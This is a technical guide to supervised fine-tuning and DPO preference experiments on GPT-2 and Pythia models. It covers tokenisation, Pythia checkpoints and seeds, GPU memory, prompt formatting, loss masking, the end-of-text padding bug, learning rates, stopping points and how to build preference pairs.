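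GPT-2 and Pythia both use byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring pieces of text. Their vocabularies come from different corpora, so their tokenisers may split the same summary into a different number of tokens. Response lengths in tokens and log-probabilities per token are therefore not directly comparable between the two models.

The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers of width 768 and about 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to the model's internal vectors. Pythia 160M is larger in total because it has separate tables for input and output, while GPT-2 uses one for both. In Pythia 70M the tables hold nearly three quarters of all parameters, which distorts comparisons of size. Pythia 2.8B is 40 times as large as Pythia 70M by name, but 133 times as large without the embeddings. Biderman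 and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses of scale.

### What Pythia's pretraining record makes possible

Pythia models of different sizes share the same training text, data order and number of training tokens. If DPO helps the 2.8-billion-parameter model more than the 410-million-parameter one, the main difference between them is therefore size. If the two models came from different developers, the cause could also be the training text or the amount of training. Pythia models do differ in other ways. The peak learning rate in pretraining falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B model, and the proportions vary, with 16 layers in the 1B model and 24 in the 410M model.

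Pythia's intermediate checkpoints let researchers vary the amount of pretraining while holding model size fixed. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues infer that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining. One could test this by running the same SFT from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000 of Pythia 1B and comparing the summaries. If SFT teaches most of the skill, the starting checkpoint should make little difference.

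The public text also makes it possible to check whether test items leaked into the training data. The IMDb reviews and Reddit posts that these studies use are older than both WebText and the Pile, so a base model may have been trained on the "unseen" test items, including the human summaries. Only OpenAI can check WebText. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in common language-modelling test sets also occurred in it. Anyone can check Pythia's training data by running the script that reproduces the training batches, which is more accurate than searching the Pile because the models weren't trained on all of it. The helpful and harmless dialogues date from 2022, after both corpora were compiled, so neither corpus can contain them.

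A leak early in pretraining is as worrying as a late one, at least for the 12B model. Biderman and colleagues gave that model the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. The sequences it had memorised were spread evenly over the whole of training.

The deduplicated models can also be compared with the standard ones to study the effect of repeated documents in the training data. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard benchmarks, so either version will do for most preference studies. Mixing the two versions in a comparison of model sizes would lose the suite's control over training data.

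#### Repeated runs and extra pretraining seeds

Small models train quickly enough to make repeating experiments practical. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 124M on 283,011 question pairs, and one pass through the data took about seven minutes on an H100. At that speed, five repetitions of a ten-pass run take about six hours. But they ran each training strategy they compared on this task only once, and they warn that the small differences between strategies are descriptive.

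Repeating the fine-tuning with a new random seed shows how much the result depends on the fine-tuning run, but not whether it is peculiar to one pretrained model. To allow that test, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining nine more times at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), giving ten models per size including the original. Each seed determines both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All the new runs use the standard Pile, so they match the standard Pythia models, not the deduplicated ones.

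Models of the same size trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy but often answered individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers, and found about 0.5 at the end of training. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, two models with that kappa give the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions. One pretrained model may therefore be enough for a preference study of average win rates, but there is more reason to use several when studying what happens to particular responses.

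Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy on at least one task. Researchers can drop these runs or report them separately, but they should decide which before seeing their own results. No extra seeds exist above 410M, so the effect of the pretraining seed remains unknown for Pythia 1B and 2.8B, the sizes used in most published preference experiments. GPT-2 has a partial equivalent. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten training runs at 124M and 355M, with 600 checkpoints each, that Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2021 as reproductions of OpenAI's models.

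### Instruction data in newer base models

OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better Language Models* as "trained simply to predict the next word", and Pythia was pretrained with the same objective. Even so, both models have seen demonstrations of tasks, and may have seen instructions followed by responses, in whatever proportion the web happened to supply them. Radford and colleagues wanted text in which tasks occur naturally, and they quote sentences from WebText, GPT-2's training set, that include both an English phrase and its French translation. Adding "TL;DR:" after a news article raised GPT-2's average score for overlap with human summaries from 15.0 to 21.4.

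Newer small models are deliberately pretrained on demonstrations. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 11 trillion tokens, some 37 times as many as were used for Pythia, and included instruction-following data, mathematics and code in the pretraining mix. DCLM, one of the two main sources of English web text, consists of pages selected by a classifier trained on instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Even without the explicit instruction data, SmolLM2's pretraining text would therefore have included an unusual number of pages that resemble good answers.

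OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, also includes instruction data in the second phase of its pretraining. This data comes from FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as prompts with answers, and it is public, so researchers can count and read the examples. Alibaba's Qwen models are harder to check. Their developers reported adding instruction data to the pretraining of Qwen2. Ben Allal and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, but the text is private, so researchers can't safely assume that it contains no instructions.

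If a base model has already learned to answer questions in pretraining, DPO without SFT will look better, and SFT less necessary, than with a model trained only on web text, because pretraining has in effect already done part of what SFT does. Pythia avoids most of this problem.

The opposite objection is that hardly anyone deploys a model like Pythia today. Ben Allal and colleagues report that SmolLM2 outperforms two other recent models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, whereas Biderman and colleagues claimed only that Pythia matched the open models of 2022. A method that helps Pythia may be pointless for a base model that already does the task well. A sensible compromise is to run the main experiment on Pythia and repeat its most important comparison on OLMo 2 or SmolLM2. If the results disagreed, that would be informative, but the cause would be unclear because the newer models differ from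 Pythia in much more than instruction data.

Pythia also allows a direct test of how instruction data in pretraining changes the effect of SFT. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the final 7% with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones and everything else the same. One could likewise repeat the final 7% with some instruction data mixed in, then measure how much less SFT adds to the altered model than to the original. Pretraining on 21 billion tokens takes far more compute than a fine-tuning run, so this experiment suits the smaller models.

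### Memory

The usual way to train these models is with the AdamW optimiser in mixed precision, which means doing most calculations with 16-bit numbers while keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for accuracy. For every parameter the graphics card then has to hold

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient,
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight,
- 8 bytes for AdamW's two running averages, of the gradient and of its square.

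The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB per billion parameters. DPO adds the frozen reference model, which takes 2 bytes per parameter in 16-bit form because it needs no gradients or running averages. Since the preference pairs are fixed, one can also compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them, and remove the reference model from memory before training starts.

PPO needs more memory. If the reference and reward models are the same size as the policy, and the value model shares the policy's weights apart from its output layer, the total is 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 bytes per parameter. A separate value model of the same size adds another 16 bytes because it is also trained, for a total of 36.

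| Model | SFT (16 bytes) | DPO (18 bytes) | PPO (20 to 36 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 2.0 GB | 2.2 GB | 2.5–4.5 GB |
| GPT-2 774M | 12 GB | 14 GB | 15–28 GB |
| Pythia 410M | 6.6 GB | 7.4 GB | 8–15 GB |
| Pythia 1B | 16 GB | 18 GB | 20–36 GB |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 GB | 25 GB | 28–50 GB |
| Pythia 2.8B | 45 GB | 50 GB | 56–101 GB |
| Pythia 6.9B | 110 GB | 124 GB | 138–248 GB |

So a consumer card with 24 GB can run full DPO on Pythia 1B, with little memory to spare. Pythia 2.8B needs an 80 GB card, and PPO with four separate models of that size doesn't fit even on that card. The 6.9B model has to be spread over several cards.

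These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that the GPU stores during each step. For a small model, activations can take up most of the memory. A batch of eight preference pairs contains 16 sequences. If each sequence has 512 tokens and GPT-2 computes a 32-bit score for all 50,257 vocabulary entries at every position, the scores alone take 1.6 GB, nearly as much as the weights, gradients and optimiser state of the 124M model together. Smaller batches and shorter sequences reduce activation memory, and recomputing activations instead of storing them reduces the memory used by the layers before the output.

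LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes everything else, cuts memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to little more than 2. Pythia 2.8B then needs about 6 GB before activations. For GPT-2 124M, LoRA saves less than 2 GB, which rarely affects whether a run fits in memory, and Feng and Yang found that it saved no time.

### Matching the question to a task and a model

Published experiments give a reasonable idea of which combinations work.

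| Question | Task | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward does a method gain for a given KL divergence? | Positive film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 774M | Rafailov and colleagues |
| Does DPO improve replies beyond SFT on chosen responses? | Helpful and harmless dialogues | Pythia 2.8B | Rafailov and colleagues |
| How do the gains change with size? | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | Pythia 1B to 6.9B | Huang and colleagues |
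| When should training switch from SFT to DPO? | Paraphrase detection | GPT-2 124M | Feng and Yang |

The film review task requires little beyond fluent text in a certain tone, and GPT-2 is good enough for that. Summarising requires a model that can keep track of a whole post, and Pythia's range of sizes helps there because performance still has room to improve. Dialogue is the most demanding task because a good reply may need knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

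Paraphrase detection is the cheapest of the four and the least like ordinary preference optimisation. The model reads two questions and decides whether they mean the same. Feng and Yang added a new output layer with two labels to GPT-2, so the model writes nothing, and they treated the correct label as chosen and the wrong one as rejected. Let z be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, the SFT loss is

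− log P(correct) = − log σ(z)

The DPO loss, as Feng and Yang print it, has no reference model and equals − log σ(βz), which is the SFT loss with z multiplied by a constant. Even with a reference model, the loss would be − log σ(β(z − z_ref)), which still only pushes z upwards. So it would not be surprising if DPO worked without SFT on this task, and Feng and Yang note that the two signals are closely similar. The reasons for SFT in the previous section concern the enormous number of responses that appear in no preference pair, and a task with only two labels has no such responses.

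Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, does involve open-ended text, but it has only 131 training poems and preference sets of 65 to 325 pairs. Film reviews would be better for a study of open-ended generation on GPT-2 124M, because creating new pairs takes only computing time.

### What these models cannot do

Radford and colleagues called the performance of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without fine-tuning "far from use-able" for practical purposes. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random (21.4 against 21.0) and often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than the 1% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of question.

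Pythia has similar limits. Biderman and colleagues tested it on sums such as 23 plus 8, and models below one billion parameters did poorly even with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Van der Wal and colleagues found that every size up to 410M scored at chance level on four of their eight benchmarks, including the harder school science questions and two tests of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

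Fine-tuning improves some of this, but if a model almost never produces a correct proof, the preference stage has little to reweight. Factual pairs pose a subtler problem. If the chosen response names the right capital city and the rejected one a wrong city, a model that hasn't learned the answer can memorise that pair, but it is likely to carry over only style to new questions, for instance that chosen responses are longer or sound more certain. A rising win rate would then not be evidence of truthfulness.

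GPT-2 and the smaller Pythias are unsuitable for studying whether preference optimisation improves mathematics, programming, factual accuracy or multi-step reasoning. They are also unsuitable for most questions about harmful abilities, because they lack those abilities whether or not they refuse. Long conversations don't fit into the context windows of GPT-2 (1,024 tokens) or Pythia (2,048 tokens). Both families were trained on overwhelmingly English text, so they can't be used to study preferences in other languages.

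Researchers often run standard benchmarks before and after the preference stage to see whether it has damaged the model's general abilities. If Pythia 410M was already guessing on a benchmark, its score can't fall, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the model is undamaged. ARC Easy, LAMBADA, PIQA and SciQ are suitable for this check because van der Wal and colleagues report that all their models beat chance on them.

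Small models are much better suited to questions about the training itself: how far the policy moves from its reference, how the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses change, when an automatic reward and an independent judge start to diverge, and how much these results vary between runs. Researchers can measure all of these on film reviews or short summaries, but the answers may not hold for larger models.

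## Running the supervised stage

The supervised stage takes little time and compute on a small model. Most mistakes that spoil it are in data handling and leave the loss curve looking normal.

### Which responses to imitate

A study that goes on to DPO can usually take its target responses from demonstrations that people wrote for the task or from the chosen responses in the preference pairs.

Demonstrations are a better choice for fine-tuning than the chosen responses if they have the right format and the model that generated the preference pairs was trained on similar demonstrations. The Reddit summaries meet both conditions. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries as well seems to add little. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a 6-billion-parameter model already trained on human-written summaries, its win rate did not improve significantly.

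SFT on the chosen responses is the right choice when the preference pairs come without demonstrations, as with the helpful and harmless dialogues. It is also worth considering when the demonstrations differ greatly from the responses in the pairs, because DPO works best when the reference model could plausibly have written those responses.

Some chosen responses are poor targets for SFT. The six pairs for each film review opening come from four ranked continuations. The best is the chosen response in three pairs, the second-best in two, and the second-worst in one, so SFT on all six chosen responses would also train on the second-worst continuation. Keeping only the best continuation for each opening avoids this.

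Targets should also contain only what the model could work out from the prompt. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in code, using target analyses written by a larger model. In one version, the larger model saw only the code, and the researchers kept its correct analyses. In the other, they told it what the flaw was before it wrote. The Qwen model trained on the first set scored about three times as high as the one trained on the second, which had learned to cite flaws and catalogue numbers unrelated to the code it was given.

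### Formatting the prompt

Huang and colleagues lay out every Reddit post the same way, with "SUBREDDIT: r/" and the forum's name, then "TITLE:", "POST:" and "TL;DR:", separated by blank lines. The preference stage and every later evaluation have to use exactly the same format, because a model that learned to summarise after "TL;DR:" may do something else after "Summary:".

A space at the end of the prompt can cause trouble. The tokenisers of GPT-2 and Pythia usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so " long" is one token. If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token and the response has to begin with "long" without its usual space, a split that is rare in pretraining text. Huang and colleagues therefore end the prompt directly after the colon and put the space at the start of the summary.

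Their prompts have at most 512 tokens. To shorten a longer prompt, their code removes everything after the last line break in the post. This reduces one prompt that they print from 519 tokens to 449. A simple cut at token 512 would break the post off mid-sentence and also remove "TL;DR:".

In the same example, this method removes the end of the story, a paragraph that the poster's summary may well mention. The model then trains on a summary of text missing from its input, which is a milder form of the fault in the code experiment. Pythia can take 2,048 tokens, so one could raise the limit, but that would use more memory and make the results harder to compare with published ones. Dropping the overlong posts is simpler.

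Summaries need a higher length limit in the preference stage than in the supervised stage. A limit of 53 Pythia tokens covers every demonstration, but responses in the preference data can be as long as 169 tokens. Most are much shorter, with a median of 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. Keeping the limit of 53 in the preference stage would still truncate the longer responses, removing the token that marks the end of each one.

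Sequences in a batch also need equal lengths, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. For training, the padding goes on the right, after the response. For generation, it goes on the left, before the prompt, because the model continues from the last position, which should hold the end of the prompt.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

The SFT loss given earlier covers only the response, but some libraries also include the prompt by default. With a post of 300 tokens and a summary of 30, ten out of eleven terms in the loss would then come from the post. The model would be trained mostly to write Reddit posts, although its task is to summarise them.

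*Masking* the prompt means leaving its tokens out of the loss. The model still receives the prompt as input but is not trained to predict it. Masking is the sensible default for summaries and dialogues, and it matches the DPO loss, which also counts only the response tokens. In a dialogue with several turns, the mask should cover everything before the final reply, including the assistant's earlier replies, because both responses in a preference pair follow the same earlier turns. The film reviews need no mask, because their prompts are just the openings of reviews.

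Including the prompt in the loss may help when demonstrations are scarce, since the posts at least teach the model the subject matter. The write-up should state whether the loss includes the prompt, because a loss averaged over posts and summaries cannot be compared with one averaged over summaries alone. For the same reason, anyone replicating the recipe of Huang and colleagues should take this setting from their released code.

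### The end-of-text error

GPT-2 and Pythia mark the end of a document with an end-of-text token. If every demonstration ends with this token and the loss includes it, the model learns to stop. Neither tokeniser has a padding token set by default, so training code very often uses the end-of-text token for padding too, which Huang and colleagues advise against.

The trouble starts when the code builds the loss mask. Padding should not count towards the loss, so the code excludes every position that holds the padding token. With a shared token, it also excludes the real end of the response:

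| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | fell | for | a | friend | end of text | padding | padding |
| In the loss, separate tokens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| In the loss, shared token | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The model now trains on every word of every summary but never on the end-of-text token that follows the last word, so it keeps writing, as it learned to do in pretraining. After a summary it may add a second summary or more of the story, and in a dialogue it often writes the user's next message. The problem is not visible in the training loss, because the missing token is only one of about thirty per example, and the held-out loss omits it too.

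The next problem appears when a reward model scores the responses. It produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-text token is valid. Huang and colleagues' code finds that token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. In the table, when padding and end-of-text have separate tokens, the first padding token is at position 6, so the code reads the score at position 5, the end of the text. When they share a token, the code treats the end-of-text token as the first padding token and reads the score at the word "friend" instead.

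Huang and colleagues print the scores along one summary that ends "leave me alone?", which show how much the position matters:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The valid score is 0.65. Reading the score one position too early gives 0.24, which is wrong but plausible. If the reward model had been trained with the same mistake, it would have learned to score the response at the last word, and the two errors would largely cancel out for responses that end properly.

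But this policy's responses run on until they reach the length limit and contain no padding, so the code takes the score at whatever token comes last. If the summary above had broken off at "leave", its score would have been −4.63.

PPO code often guards against this by giving every response without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1. This works if most responses end. If the policy never learned to stop, nearly every response gets −1, whether good or bad, and the reward contains no information about quality. The rule can backfire even with a policy that does stop, because −1 is a penalty only for responses that would otherwise score higher. The SFT summary in this report's first example scored −3.42, so on that judge's scale it would have scored higher by not ending.

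DPO has no reward model that could read a score from the wrong token position, but it is unlikely to teach the policy to end its summaries if the supervised stage did not. If the DPO code uses the same mask as the supervised stage, the log-probabilities of both responses omit the end-of-text token. If the mask is correct, both responses end with the token, and raising its probability by the same factor in both leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The preference pairs can teach the policy which of two summaries is better, but they contain almost no evidence that a summary should end.

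One remedy is to add a separate padding token. GPT-2's embedding table has exactly one row per token, so the new token needs an extra row. Another is to build the mask from the length of each response rather than from which token appears. Before training, one can test for the error by printing the tokens in one batch that count towards the loss and checking that the last one in each example is the end-of-text token.

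### The open recipe for Pythia

Huang and colleagues used these settings for the Reddit summaries:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, deduplicated versions |
| Data | 116,722 posts with the posters' own summaries, one epoch |
| Batch size | 128, which gives 912 steps |
| Optimiser | AdamW, epsilon 1e-5 |
| Learning rate | 3e-6, falling along a cosine curve |
| Dropout | Off |
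| Precision | Mixed, with 16-bit bfloat16 numbers |

They fully fine-tuned each model size with four random seeds and used the same learning rate for all three sizes, as well as for the reward models and PPO. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a good rate for each stage separately. A single rate makes the recipe much easier to reproduce, but there is no reason to think it is the best one for every size. The summaries did overlap more with the posters' own as the models got larger, as one would expect if the setup was working.

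Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets a slightly different log-probability each time. This is harmless in SFT, where Huang and colleagues turned dropout off only for consistency. In PPO, it makes the KL penalty unreliable. In DPO, it would give the policy and the reference model different log-probabilities at the first step, when they are still the same model. GPT-2's standard configuration sets dropout to 10%, so anyone running PPO or DPO on GPT-2 has to turn it off.

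### A lower learning rate

The usual learning rate for SFT on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters is 2e-5. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that a lower rate led to better models after DPO.

Wang and colleagues start from an objective that rewards matching the demonstrations and applies a KL penalty for departing from the base model. They show that, when total variation measures the match, this objective reduces to maximising the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the demonstrations, apart from constants. The reference term does not depend on the policy, so it has no effect on the gradient. The result is ordinary SFT, with nothing in the loss to keep the policy near the base model. They propose smaller steps as a crude substitute, though the theory doesn't determine how small they should be.

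Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned on UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, with the same DPO settings in every case. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed stronger model. The win rates are corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

| Base model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
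|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2e-5 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5e-6 | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2e-5 | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1e-6 | 6.7% | 21.5% |

The difference was at most one point after SFT, but after DPO it grew to two points for Llama and six for Mistral. The learning rate may not be the only difference between the models, because Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves but used another team's released checkpoints for the higher rate. The benefit also wasn't universal. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, the Mistral model's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

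Nobody has shown that this holds for GPT-2 or the smaller Pythias. The Pythia recipe's rate of 3e-6 lies between the two lower rates, but small models generally need higher learning rates than large ones, as in Pythia's pretraining settings, so 3e-6 might be too low for Pythia 160M to learn the task in one epoch. Trying 3e-6, 1e-5 and 3e-5 would be a reasonable start, provided the comparison includes the results after DPO.

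### When to stop

In the main text of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues say they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews "until convergence", but in the appendix they say they trained it for one epoch on a subset of the reviews. Both descriptions can be true if the loss had levelled off by the end of that epoch. But they give neither the size of the subset nor the number of steps, so two careful replications could start DPO from quite different reference models.

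Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that keeping the SFT model with the best score often does not give the best model after the second stage. Most of these studies used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rather than DPO.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, ran the largest of these tests. They trained hundreds of models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. With Mistral 12B, accuracy after SFT kept rising for four epochs, but final accuracy levelled off after two. With Qwen3 4B, more SFT made the final model worse. Limiting SFT to one epoch can still be a mistake, because in most experiments two epochs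 on half the data beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Two other measurements predicted the final ranking better. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rises when a model trains for too long, even while its accuracy still improves. The other is *Pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

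Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a Pass@1 of 1.6% and a Pass@64 of 69%. The second number says more about what reinforcement learning can achieve, because a rare correct answer can become a common one if the model produces it at all.

| Predictor of final accuracy | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 12B |
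|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These are rank correlations across runs that differ in the number of examples and epochs, and 1 would mean the order was predicted perfectly. Held-out loss works only for models trained on the same kind of data. The Llama and Mistral models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the results may not carry over to base models.

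*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several first-stage losses on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The loss with the best scores before reinforcement learning produced the worst model afterwards, worse than ordinary SFT, and Pass@k at large k didn't always predict the order correctly. Overtraining doesn't always do harm. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), 1,000 steps of SFT weren't enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and longer training helped a great deal. At 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorised its data, and the final result was neither much better nor worse.

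There is less evidence on DPO itself, and it is mixed. *From SFT to RL* varied the number of SFT epochs on its code task and found that DPO from a five-epoch checkpoint scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than DPO from a one-epoch checkpoint. The SFT score also rose with the number of epochs, so on this task it predicted the score after DPO well. Wang and colleagues started DPO from early SFT checkpoints on general instructions and found that the benefit of further SFT had levelled off by about 150 steps, or about 19,000 conversations.

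The difficulty of the task probably explains the difference. A 4-billion-parameter model needs a lot of practice to analyse a security flaw, but only a few examples to learn that it should answer a question. Summaries and film reviews are closer to the second case. Overtraining may also harm DPO on downloaded pairs less than it harms reinforcement learning, which has nothing to compare when the model always gives the same answer. DPO loses that advantage if the study draws its pairs from the SFT model.

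With a small model, it is practical to test several lengths of SFT. One can run SFT for half an epoch, one epoch and three epochs, run the same DPO from each, and choose by the win rate on validation prompts. Feng and Yang varied when training switched from SFT to DPO on GPT-2 124M. The SFT runs should be separate rather than checkpoints from a single long run. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still high halfway through a long run, so a checkpoint taken there is not equivalent to a finished run of half the length.

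### Before the preference stage

For these checks, a few hundred held-out prompts and the sampling settings planned for the final evaluation are enough.

- Stopping: count the responses that end with the end-of-text token before they reach the length limit, which should be well above the longest demonstration. A share near zero almost certainly means the masking error. If most end but a fifth do not, longer training may help.
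- Format: read fifty responses. They should do the task from the first word and contain no second summary, no invented user message and no leftover pieces of the prompt. Poor text may also mean that the base model is too small. Rafailov and colleagues moved to GPT-2-large because the default model for the film review task wrote low-quality text.
- Held-out loss: compute it on response tokens only, with the end-of-text token included, and compare it with the base model's loss on the same tokens. It should be clearly lower. If it has started to rise again, go back to a shorter run.
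- Variety: sample eight responses to each of a hundred prompts. If they are nearly identical, pairs drawn from this model will give a labeller little to choose between, and PPO will have little to work with. A shorter run or a lower learning rate may restore some variety.

Save the model that passes together with its tokeniser, padding token and prompt layout.

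## Building the preference pairs and running the preference stage

The model saved after the supervised stage becomes both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO. DPO also needs preference pairs, and how one builds them can matter as much as the training settings.

### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair can be two samples from the SFT model, two responses by other models from a public dataset, or a human-written response and a model sample.

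#### Samples from one's own model

Pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model match the reference model best, but they need labels. In Rafailov and colleagues' film review task, a sentiment classifier labels all six pairs from the four continuations of each opening, so no human labelling is needed. The default classifier gave somewhat inaccurate scores, so they used a larger one. Reading fifty labelled pairs before training on all 150,000 is a worthwhile check.

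Suppose the continuations of one opening get these scores:

| Continuation | Score | Pairs in which it is chosen | Pairs in which it is rejected | Net push at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| B | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

All pairs have equal weight at the first step, so their pushes add up and C goes down overall, even though it beats D. The loss does not depend on the size of the score difference, so A against B, which is nearly a tie, counts as much as A against D. One may therefore want to drop pairs with very close scores. All six pairs from an opening should go in the same set, either training or validation, because splitting them would put training responses in the validation pairs.

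Drawing more samples per prompt gives better chosen responses. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, drew six and kept the best and the worst, as scored by a reward model. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, compared pairs of two samples with pairs in which the best of 16 samples faced a random one of the other 15. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, standard formulas give the average quality of the pairs, here in standard deviations:

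| Construction | Samples per pair | Chosen response, above the average sample | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Four samples, all six pairs | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Six samples, best against worst | 6 | 1.27 | 2.53 |
| Sixteen samples, best against a random other | 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |

The six-pair construction gets more pairs out of each sample, but the pairs are no better on average than pairs of two samples. The formulas fit real data quite well. Using the scores of the two-sample pairs that Morimura and colleagues made with Pythia 1.4B, the formulas predict average scores of 1.08 for the chosen responses and −0.99 for the rejected responses in the best-of-16 pairs. The measured averages were 1.22 and −1.00. Drawing many samples takes more compute and also makes the top-scoring response more likely to be one that the labelling model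 overrates.

#### Public datasets

Public preference pairs are free, but how they were built affects what a model learns from them. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 instructions, each with four outputs written by different language models and scored by GPT-4. The version used for DPO takes the highest-scoring output as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*). A small model trained on these pairs learns GPT-4's judgement of text written mostly by stronger models, rather than human preferences.

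Responses from different models also differ more in length than responses from the same model. Pan and colleagues measured the length difference within each pair as a share of the longer response. It averaged 0.47 in UltraFeedback, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 in pairs they had sampled from a single model. This average does not show how often the longer response is the chosen one, so one should count that separately.

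In the Reddit summary data, Huang and colleagues found 47 combinations of summary sources in the training pairs and 241 in the validation pairs. Low accuracy on the validation pairs may therefore reflect unfamiliar summaries rather than a failed run. Holding out a few per cent of the training posts gives a fairer check.

#### A human-written response against a model sample

This construction needs no judge, because the human response is always chosen. It would suit a task like Feng and Yang's sonnet completion, where the poet's own continuation is available. But the label only records who wrote each text, not which is better.

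The consequence follows from a short calculation. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a person writes response y, and suppose the rejected responses come from the reference model. Given two responses a and b, the chance that a is the human one is

p(a) π_ref(b) / [p(a) π_ref(b) + p(b) π_ref(a)] = σ( log [p(a)/π_ref(a)] − log [p(b)/π_ref(b)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log [p/π_ref] as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

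π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [p(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^(1/β)

At β = 1, the best policy is p, the distribution of human responses, which is also the target of SFT on those responses. At β = 0.1, the ratio of human to model probability is raised to the tenth power, so a response that people write twice as often as the model does gains a factor of 1,024 relative to one that both write equally often. DPO then exaggerates every habit that separates people from the model, including typing errors and unusual lengths. A β close to 1 is safer here. Both responses in a pair also need identical formatting, or the policy may learn little more than a formatting difference such as a stray space.

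### When the chosen response is poor

DPO treats a chosen response as good because it beat the rejected one, even if the policy could already write something better. Morimura and colleagues measured this effect in Pythia 160M on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They compared a training set of only best-of-16 pairs with one in which half the pairs were ordinary two-sample pairs. Over five runs, DPO did clearly worse when trained on the mixed set, while PPO did about equally well with either.

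To address this, they filter the preference pairs during training, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. Before each epoch, the policy writes one new response to every prompt, and the reward model scores both it and the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, they discard the pair for the rest of the run, so the filter becomes stricter as the policy improves. With Pythia 1.4B, filtered DPO on the mixed set did about as well as ordinary DPO on the best-of-16 set.

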